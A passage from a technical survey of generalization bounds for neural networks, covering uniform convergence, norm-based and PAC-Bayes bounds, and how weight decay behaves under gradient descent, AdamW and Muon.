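Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in ReLU networks with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They used m training points, with m between 4,000 and 65,000, and the test error fell as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a sample as probable as the original. The networks misclassified every point in the new sample. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent finds a decision boundary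 that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new inputs but make any uniform guarantee useless.

They say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. But weight decay does not seem to help in their linear example. With a loss such as cross-entropy, all the training examples contribute almost equally, so the penalized solution stays close to a multiple of the same signed sum. Weight decay shortens the weight vector without changing its direction, so the vector makes the same mistakes on the reversed sample.

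### What uniform convergence can still explain

The classifier in these examples does badly on an artificial sample and well on new data, which is harmless, since a learner needs protection from the opposite. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument applies only to two-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques bound the two-sided quantity and are not easy to make purely one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limit.

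Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier and bound the difference between the two by other means. In the linear example, a natural stand-in drops the noise part of the weights, which leaves a handful of coordinates and gives a small bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this stand-in, but thought a bound for it would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. That objection seems fair if only the stand-in is bounded, but weaker if the difference is also bounded.

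*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) avoids the difficulty in another way, by bounding the error only of predictors that fit the sample exactly. This excludes pairs like the one above, of a classifier and a sample it gets entirely wrong. The paper studies linear regression with Gaussian data, where there can be so many coordinates that many weight vectors fit the sample exactly, noise included. The bound depends on the Gaussian width of the class, which is similar to the Rademacher complexity but uses normal random numbers instead of coin tosses. For weight vectors of limited length, it recovers an earlier result that the shortest vector fitting the data exactly can approach the best possible error. In linear regression, that vector is also the limit of the weight decay solution as λ goes to zero. So a limit on the l2 norm does explain good generalization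 in at least one linear model that fits noise perfectly.

A different reply is that a bound may identify a useful preference in training without being numerically tight. For example, Parkinson and colleagues' guarantee requires more examples than anyone could collect, yet their analysis still separates two-layer from three-layer networks. Zhang and Louis similarly think that bounds for modern networks are best read as diagnostics for comparing training runs. They cite a 2023 result by Gastpar and colleagues that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterized networks.

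### Measures that change when the test error does not

A diagnostic must change when the test error changes, and only then. Zhang and Louis argue that many measures computed from trained weights don't meet this requirement. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found that changing either the learning rate or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) hardly affected the test error.

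The path norm, computed here by squaring the weights before summing over routes, varied greatly with the optimizer and learning rate. On small samples, at a learning rate of 0.01, it was about 10^5 with momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries part of each step over to the next, and near 0.1 with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 10^5 and 10^6. As the sample grew, the path norm fell steadily with momentum but not with Adam at 0.01.

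One of their measures is √(S/m), the overall l2 norm divided by √m. After the network had fit every training example, this measure kept rising under Adam but stayed level under momentum, although accuracy was similar. A related PAC-Bayes measure, which contains S directly, varies less with the training settings but hardly changes with the dataset. Its values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although the tasks differ widely in difficulty.

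Normalization layers cause a more basic problem, because they rescale the signals inside a network so that multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the function unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a weight decay that changes suitably, though the weights differ in size. With momentum 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, their conditions allow the weights to grow by an extra factor of 1/0.9995 per step. After 10,000 steps the weights are about 150 times as large as in ordinary training, and S is about 22,000 times as large. Many of the networks people train have normalization. The guarantee for weight decay does not cover them, and the raw value of S means very little for them.

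Zhang and Louis also discuss the objection that a good measure should depend on the optimizer, since the optimizer influences which solution training finds. They accept this where the predictions change, but criticize measures that change by orders of magnitude while the predictions stay almost the same.

### Distance from the start in wide two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer, weight-based bounds have recently come down to useful sizes. Lei and Xie's bound of April 2026 replaces the norm product with

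κ = |v_1| ‖u_1 − u_1⁰‖ + … + |v_H| ‖u_H − u_H⁰‖,

where u_j⁰ holds the starting weights of hidden neuron j. This is a path norm of the changes that training made. For a single output, κ is never larger than the hidden layer's Frobenius distance from its start times the norm of the output layer, and it can be smaller by a factor of √H. If training moves one neuron by a distance of 1 and all output weights are 1/√H, the product is 1 and κ is 1/√H. The bound also contains a term for how strongly the starting weights respond to the inputs. By their formula, the logarithmic width factor is about 8 at 64 neurons and 12 at 262,144.

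They tested the bound on two-class problems, distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 images) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). They scaled all inputs to length 1 and trained ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden neurons, or up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets. None of the earlier bounds they computed did, including those based on counting weights, Frobenius norms, spectral norms and the ordinary path norm. The widest network had more than 10,000 weights per training example.

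This is real progress, but the conditions were favorable. Both tasks are fairly easy, and training ended once the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Short training at a learning rate of 0.001 keeps the weights near their starting values, where such a bound is smallest. There is no comparable result for deeper networks, and Magen and Shamir's negative results on starting weights apply to some of the possible routes to one. Weight decay also does not penalize κ, because it pulls the weights toward zero, not toward their starting values.

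### Bounds that use something other than S

Li and Xu keep the idea of a bound computed from the trained network but replace the weight norms with the effective rank of the learned features, meaning roughly the number of directions in which the signals entering a layer vary appreciably. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap is

√( (1/m) × sum over layers of (width before + width after) × effective rank ).

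S appears only inside a logarithm. In the widest MNIST network tested, the later hidden layers had 4,096 neurons each and effective ranks between 12 and 59. The resulting complexity fell from 6.4 × 10^7 to 4.8 × 10^7 as the number of weights rose from 6 million to 115 million, so the bound improves with width. But dividing by the 60,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 33 and 28, still far above 1. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 13 at 20 layers and 7 at 110. The version that one can compute from the training sample alone also depends on a condition that Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

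Bounds well below 1 have existed since 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes methods to obtain one for MNIST. Of these bounds, theirs is the most similar to S, because it uses the distance of the weights from their starting values, relative to the amount of noise added to them. It holds for a noisy network whose weights and noise they optimized to make the bound small. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later refined this approach. Lotfi and colleagues instead compressed the network and used the length of its compressed description.

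Two methods from 2026 bound the error of the original network without adding noise or compressing it. Bazinet and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, for which a good guarantee is available. The original network can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. They estimate that rate on images set aside from training, without using the labels. They trained their best surrogate on a random subset of the images, so the remaining labelled images served as a test set for it.

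Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, derive a bound from the signals in the last hidden layer. They divide the training data into five parts, train a network on four of them, and classify each image in the fifth by a vote among the training images whose last-layer signals are closest to its own. The bound is the sum of three measured rates, plus allowances for chance: the error of this vote, its disagreement with the network, and the disagreement between that network and the one trained on all the data. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the allowances raise their total from 8.7% to 12.4%.

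The table gives the test error followed by the bound. The figures for the three older methods are those that Göring and colleagues collected.

| Method | Used in place of S | Network covered | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Distance from the start, relative to noise | Noisy | 2.5%, 17% | |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Divergence of noisy weights from a prior | Noisy | 1.4%, 2.3% | |
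| Lotfi and colleagues | Length of a compressed description | Compressed | 1%, 11.6% | bound 58.2% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Surrogate's error plus disagreement | Original | 0.5%, 1.8% | 5.8%, 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | Error of a vote among similar images, plus two disagreement rates | Original | 0.6%, 2.6% | 4.3%, 12.4% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 44.6% for a network with a test error of 19.4%. But their method fails when the learned features are poor. Transformers usually need more data, and a small one had a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 and a bound of 99.3%.

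The last two methods are tight because they measure errors on images that the relevant network did not see in training, as an ordinary test set does. They certify a particular network after the fact and do not use the size of its weights. Unlike a bound in terms of S, they cannot be used to choose in advance which networks to prefer. Göring and colleagues offer one reason why bounds based on weights are so loose. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of an 18-layer ResNet, the accuracy of the network's own output fell to 67%, while the vote based on its last-layer signals still reached 84%. The final layer is the fragile part, and a bound that allows for changes to every weight must include changes to that layer.

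## Does training with weight decay keep the total norm small?

The guarantees so far cover every network whose sum of squared weights S is below some limit. Training with weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step but does not enforce that limit, and its effect on S depends on the optimizer.

In plain gradient descent with step size η, multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)S to the loss. A network with all weights at zero has a logistic loss of ln 2 on every example and no penalty, so (λ/2)S is at most ln 2 at the minimizer of the penalized objective. With λ = 0.0005, S is then at most 2,773, whatever the width or depth.

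Training may stop far from the minimizer. If every step lowers the penalized objective, S never exceeds S_0 + 2L_0/λ, where S_0 and L_0 are the sum of squares and the loss at the start. But S_0 grows with width, and decay shrinks it so slowly that a short run keeps much of its starting norm. With a step size of 0.1, a weight whose loss gradient is zero takes about 13,900 steps to halve, or 30 passes through MNIST at 128 images per step.

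### Adam with a penalty, and AdamW

Most large models train with some form of Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Let m be a running average of g and v a running average of g². There are two ways to add weight decay:

- Adam with an l2 penalty sets g = (loss gradient) + λw and moves w to w − ηm/√v.
- AdamW sets g = (loss gradient) and moves w to w − ηm/√v − ηλw.

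When the loss includes an l2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ = 0.01, and the gradients fluctuate around zero with typical size 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The penalty then shrinks the first weight by 0.01η per step and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW shrinks both by 0.01η because it applies weight decay separately from the division by √v. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, attributes AdamW's entire advantage over Adam to this separation.

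AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient, so its steps no longer correspond to penalizing S. If Adam with the penalty converges, it does so where g = 0, which is a stationary point of the penalized objective. AdamW has no such objective. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so AdamW's steps don't change. In a penalized objective, the same change would make the penalty count for a tenth as much relative to the loss.

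### AdamW limits the largest weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, worked out where AdamW ends up if it converges. Their theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, that the step sizes never increase but sum to infinity, and that v is averaged over at least as long a window as m. The end point satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the plain training loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. If the loss is convex, the end point minimizes it within those limits.

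A simplified version of Adam shows why. Suppose each weight moves by η against the sign of its gradient and then decays. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 10 loses η to decay at each step and can gain at most η, so it cannot grow. A weight of 3 loses only 0.3η, which the gradient steps can restore. At the end point, a weight between −10 and 10 has a loss gradient of zero, as it would without decay, whereas under an l2 penalty every weight's loss gradient would be −λw.

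The limit applies to the end point of training, and weights can exceed it before then. Xie and Li trained a small language model with λ = 1 and λ = 2, using all the data at every step. The largest weight fell to 1/λ for three choices of Adam's β settings. It did not with the default settings, because λη was larger than the rate at which v decays. The limit is very loose for the smaller λ that people normally use. Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, trained a ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2 with λ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the limit on each weight was between 10 and 100. The largest weight always stayed below this limit.

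Noisy gradients make AdamW's decay more like a penalty again. If noise dominates the gradients, √v is roughly r, the noise level of each weight's gradient, and the weight settles where its average gradient equals −λrw. That is the stationary condition for a penalty of (λ/2)rw², which is stronger for weights with noisier gradients. Li and colleagues give a one-weight example whose best value is 5. With noisy gradients, AdamW did not reach it for λ = 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, although the corresponding 1/λ limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all above 5. By the condition above, the weight settles near 2.2 when λ = 0.01.

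Chou estimates the size of S that results from noise. If the updates are independent of the weights, each step multiplies S by (1 − ηλ)² and adds η²C, where C is the average squared length of an update. The two effects balance at

S ≈ ηC/(2λ).

Adam's updates have a typical size near 1 for every weight, so C is on the order of the number of weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, S is then about 1/200 of the number of weights. For the depth-3 network on 784 inputs, S is about 8,900 at width 1,000 and 27,900 at width 2,000. This estimate is rough, but it grows with width, which the guarantee was supposed to avoid.

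### Muon limits the spectral norm

Muon, a newer optimizer, takes the averaged gradient of each weight matrix, keeps its singular directions and sets all its singular values to 1, so every step has the same spectral norm. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with AdamW's kind of decay minimizes the plain loss subject to each matrix having spectral norm at most 1/λ. Any excess over this limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, and a matrix within the limit stays within it. They prove convergence to points that satisfy the first-order conditions, even with noisy gradients, but only for losses with Lipschitz gradients, which ReLU networks do not have.

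With AdamW and Muon, as with any optimizer whose updates have size at most 1 in some norm, weight decay limits the weights' size in that norm to 1/λ. Xie and Li prove this for any norm when each step goes in the steepest direction. Gradient descent with every update rescaled to Euclidean length 1 therefore minimizes the loss subject to √S ≤ 1/λ, which is the class that the width-independent guarantee covers.

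The table compares the largest S that each rule permits when λ = 0.1. The first two rows refer to the whole network, and the last two to a single layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs.

| Training rule | What weight decay does | Largest S |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, at the minimizer | Penalizes S | 14 |
| Gradient descent with updates of length 1 | Limits √S to 1/λ | 100 |
| Muon | Limits each spectral norm to 1/λ | 100,000 |
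| AdamW | Limits each weight to 1/λ | 100,000,000 |

The second rule does not train language models as well. Xie and Li cite experiments by Kunstner and colleagues (2022) in which rescaling the updates of gradient descent did not close the gap to Adam, but replacing each coordinate of the update with its sign did.

The results for AdamW and Muon do not concern generalization, but one can infer from them that training a ReLU network with either optimizer at a given λ does not by itself give a width-independent guarantee. AdamW's limit on the largest weight is an overall l_p limit with p infinite, and Neyshabur and colleagues showed that only p ≤ 2 gives such a guarantee, because for larger p a network can get around the limit by copying neurons. Muon's limit on the spectral norm is also not enough, since Vardi and colleagues found that the number of points ReLU networks can shatter under this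 limit grows with the width. A particular trained network may still have a small S, but one has to measure S to know.

The limit on single weights has other uses. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, use it to keep all the weights of a transformer in one bounded set throughout training. An l2 penalty would not be enough for their proof, because a transformer's gradients can grow with the cube of the weights.

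### Normalization layers

S means very little for networks with normalization layers. Such a layer subtracts the mean of a group of signals and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it. Shrinking those weights towards zero therefore lowers the penalty without changing the network's output, so the penalized objective has no minimizer.

Decay still affects training by changing the effective step size. Let w be the vector of weights before a normalization layer. Scaling w by a positive factor does not change the loss, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w, and at 10w it is a tenth as long. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent turns w through an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖. This angle falls as 1/‖w‖², so the direction of w changes more slowly when w is longer.

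Each perpendicular step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of w, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². When these amounts are equal, w turns by √(2ηλ) radians per step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the angle is 0.01 radians, and doubling λ raises it to 0.014. Here weight decay sets how fast the direction of w changes, which several papers listed by Xie and Li describe as a change in the effective learning rate.

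This account may apply less well to transformers, where many weight matrices have no normalization layer directly after them. Chou trained an image transformer on ImageNet with a modified AdamW that cancelled the growth in length from perpendicular updates. Its accuracy was 77.15%, against 77.45% with ordinary AdamW, and the weight norms hardly changed. Normalization layers also have their own scale weights, and Li and colleagues note that people usually exempt these from decay.

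### Small norm relative to the margin

Even without decay, gradient descent tends toward solutions that favor the guarantee. If a ReLU network without offsets or normalization already classifies every training example correctly, further training on the logistic loss keeps enlarging its weights, and S grows without limit.

The bounds, however, depend on P/γ, which does not change when all the weights grow by the same factor. If the normalized margin γ̄ is the smallest margin on the training set after rescaling the network to S = 1, then P/γ is at most 1/(d^{d/2} γ̄). Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards better generalization*, summarize results by Lyu and Li and, separately, Ji and Telgarsky on the direction in which the weights grow. According to this summary, the direction approaches one that maximizes the margin, which is the same as having the smallest S among networks with margin 1.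 The proofs establish first-order conditions for a maximum, so the limit need not be the best network overall.

Gradient descent's tendency toward solutions with a small l2 norm may not carry over to other optimizers. Xie and Li cite Wilson and colleagues (2017) on linear regression, where gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest l2 norm, while adaptive methods can end with weights of equal magnitude, which makes the largest weight small rather than the l2 norm.

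Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters*, study the network that minimizes the loss plus an explicit penalty of strength λ. They prove that as λ goes to zero, its normalized margin approaches the largest possible value, for any depth and width. For example, at depth 2, a logistic loss of 0.001 requires an output of about 6.9. A network with normalized margin 1/8 reaches it with S = 55, and one with 1/16 needs S = 110. Both have the same training loss, so even a tiny penalty favors the first.

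Combining this with the bound of Golowich and colleagues, they get a test error for the minimizer of order

B / (γ̄ d^{(d−1)/2} √m),

where γ̄ is now the largest normalized margin that the architecture allows. A wider network can imitate a narrower one, so γ̄ never falls as the width grows, and the bound can only improve.

### A task where the penalty helps

Wei and colleagues also constructed a task on which a small S provably makes a difference. Each input has D coordinates. For label +1, the first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and for label −1 they are (0, 1) or (0, −1), with all four cases equally likely. The other D − 2 coordinates are coin tosses between +1 and −1, unrelated to the label.

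Four hidden neurons are enough, because |x_1| − |x_2| equals the label. This network has S = 8, P = 4 and a margin of 1, and the inputs have length about √D. Its complexity bound is 8√(D/m), so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to D. The constant is large, since reducing the complexity term of the margin inequality to 0.1 takes about 25,600 examples per coordinate. The minimizer with a very small penalty has a normalized margin at least nearly as large as this network's, so the same bound applies to it.

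When a very wide network starts from large random weights and trains without decay, its neurons barely change, and it behaves like a linear predictor whose features are the gradients of the output at the starting weights. Its predictions are weighted sums of the similarities, measured in those features, between a new input and the training inputs. This similarity function is called the network's neural tangent kernel. Wei and colleagues prove that with fewer than about D² examples, every such weighted sum errs on at least a constant fraction of new inputs. For D = 100, the kernel needs on the order of 10,000 examples, compared with on the order of 100 for the penalized network.

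The kernel fails because its features are fixed before training, so it cannot concentrate on the two informative coordinates among D. On these inputs the label equals x_1² − x_2², but about D²/2 products of two coordinates might have mattered. An l2 penalty on a network's weights favors aligning a few neurons with those two coordinates.

In a simulation, Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 examples with 20 coordinates each, labelled by a smaller network. They started from large weights and compared training with λ = 0.0005 to training without a penalty. Training error reached zero within 50 steps, but they continued for 20,000. The penalized network ended with a larger margin and better test accuracy, and many more of its neurons had changed which examples they were active on.

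The theorem is about the minimizer, which training may not find. The same paper proves that training does find it, in a polynomial number of steps, for two-layer networks of infinite width under a version of gradient descent that continually replaces a tiny fraction of the neurons with random ones. The proof assumes differentiable activations, which excludes the ReLU, and does not extend to finite networks.

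### When no algorithm can find the small network

Neyshabur and colleagues proved that this gap cannot be closed in general. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function that a two-layer ReLU network computes with margin 1 and a moderate norm. The result covers any training method and any form of learned predictor.

An example of such functions is a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form w_j·x ≥ b_j with whole numbers as coefficients and inputs of +1 and −1. The function

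1 − 2σ(b_1 − w_1·x) − 2σ(b_2 − w_2·x) − …

equals 1 when all the conditions hold and is at most −1 when any of them fails. With D = 100, ten conditions and coefficients of 0, 1 or −1, a network with S of about 4,000 can compute it. Computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can learn such lists when the number of conditions grows with D.

A moderate number of examples can be enough under the guarantee even when finding a small-norm network that fits them takes too long. The infinite-width result does not contradict this, since no computer can simulate infinitely many neurons. The hardness result rules out a proof that gradient descent with weight decay always finds a small-norm solution when one exists, but it does not imply that training fails on ordinary data.

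### Does decay drive layers towards low rank?

In deep networks, a limit on S favors minimizers with low-rank layers, and there is some evidence that training moves toward low rank. Low rank brings a layer's Frobenius norm close to its spectral norm, but this does not improve the bound from Sellke's refinement.

Each step of gradient descent adds a matrix to the weight matrix whose rank is at most the number of examples in the batch, and decay gradually erases the older additions. This alone does not guarantee a low rank. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, additions from roughly the last 20,000 steps are still present, which is enough to give any ordinary matrix full rank. Galanti and Poggio (2022) therefore assume that the weights converge, and bound the rank by the batch size times the number of patches in the layer's input.

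Chen, Yi and Yang replace convergence with a condition on the gradients. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and batches of k examples, and assume that at the end of training the penalized gradient of every possible batch has norm at most ε. The first-layer matrix W_1 is then within 2kε/λ of a rank-one matrix. When ε = 0, this is because two batches that differ in one example both have zero gradient, so those two examples must contribute the same matrix to the gradient. All examples therefore contribute the same rank-one matrix, and W_1 is a multiple of it.

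This condition is strict because each row of the matrix that example i contributes is a multiple of x_i. If two training inputs are not parallel, their contributions can be equal only if both are zero, which makes W_1 zero too. With two perpendicular inputs and a small ε, the norm of W_1 is at most √2 · 2kε/λ, about the same as the theorem's margin of error. We therefore learn little from the theorem about real data when W_1 is large enough to be useful.

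Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In both regression and classification, they found low-rank weight matrices only when training with weight decay. They also derive a generalization bound for low-rank networks in which H + D replaces HD under the square root. At width 1,000 with 784 inputs, this makes the bound about 21 times smaller, but it still grows with width.

### An analysis of the whole training run

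Much of the theory describes either the minimizer or the end of training. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (September 2026) analyze how test error changes during training with weight decay in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*. They study residual networks trained with squared loss and gradient descent on all the data at once. The activation function must equal a power series near every point, which excludes the ReLU. One layer must have more weights than the number of examples times the input dimension, which is about 47 million for MNIST.

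They prove that the penalized objective keeps falling until the weights come close to zero. Their bound on S during training is the starting value plus at most 2L_0/λ, as in the simple argument above, so it also grows with width. To show that the training loss becomes small, they assume that the weights with zero training loss form a barrier between the starting point and the origin. As decay pulls the weights inwards, the weights have to pass close to this barrier, where the training loss is small.

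The bound on test error relies on dividing the input space into cells, each containing one training example. The expected squared error is then at most three times the sum of three parts: how much the network's output varies within a cell, how badly it fits the training labels, and how far the true function differs from the training label within the cell. Weight decay acts on the first part, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ per step, down to a floor. The floor is low if the layers respond to rescaling almost as a power function would and the loss gradient is small compared with λ.

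This may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. The network can fit the labels quickly, but the variation within cells takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to fall by a factor of e, or 10,000 steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005.

However, the floor makes these settings doubtful. The theorem bounds the loss gradient only to order η, and the floor includes this gradient divided by λ. Here η/λ is 200, so the floor is high unless the constants are very small. Reducing η to a tenth of λ would lower the ratio to 0.1 but lengthen the time to 20 million steps.

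The third part is a more serious limitation because training cannot reduce it. If each cell contains the inputs closest to its training example, this part is the error of a nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The bound is always at least three times that error, so it cannot explain why trained networks do better than nearest neighbors.
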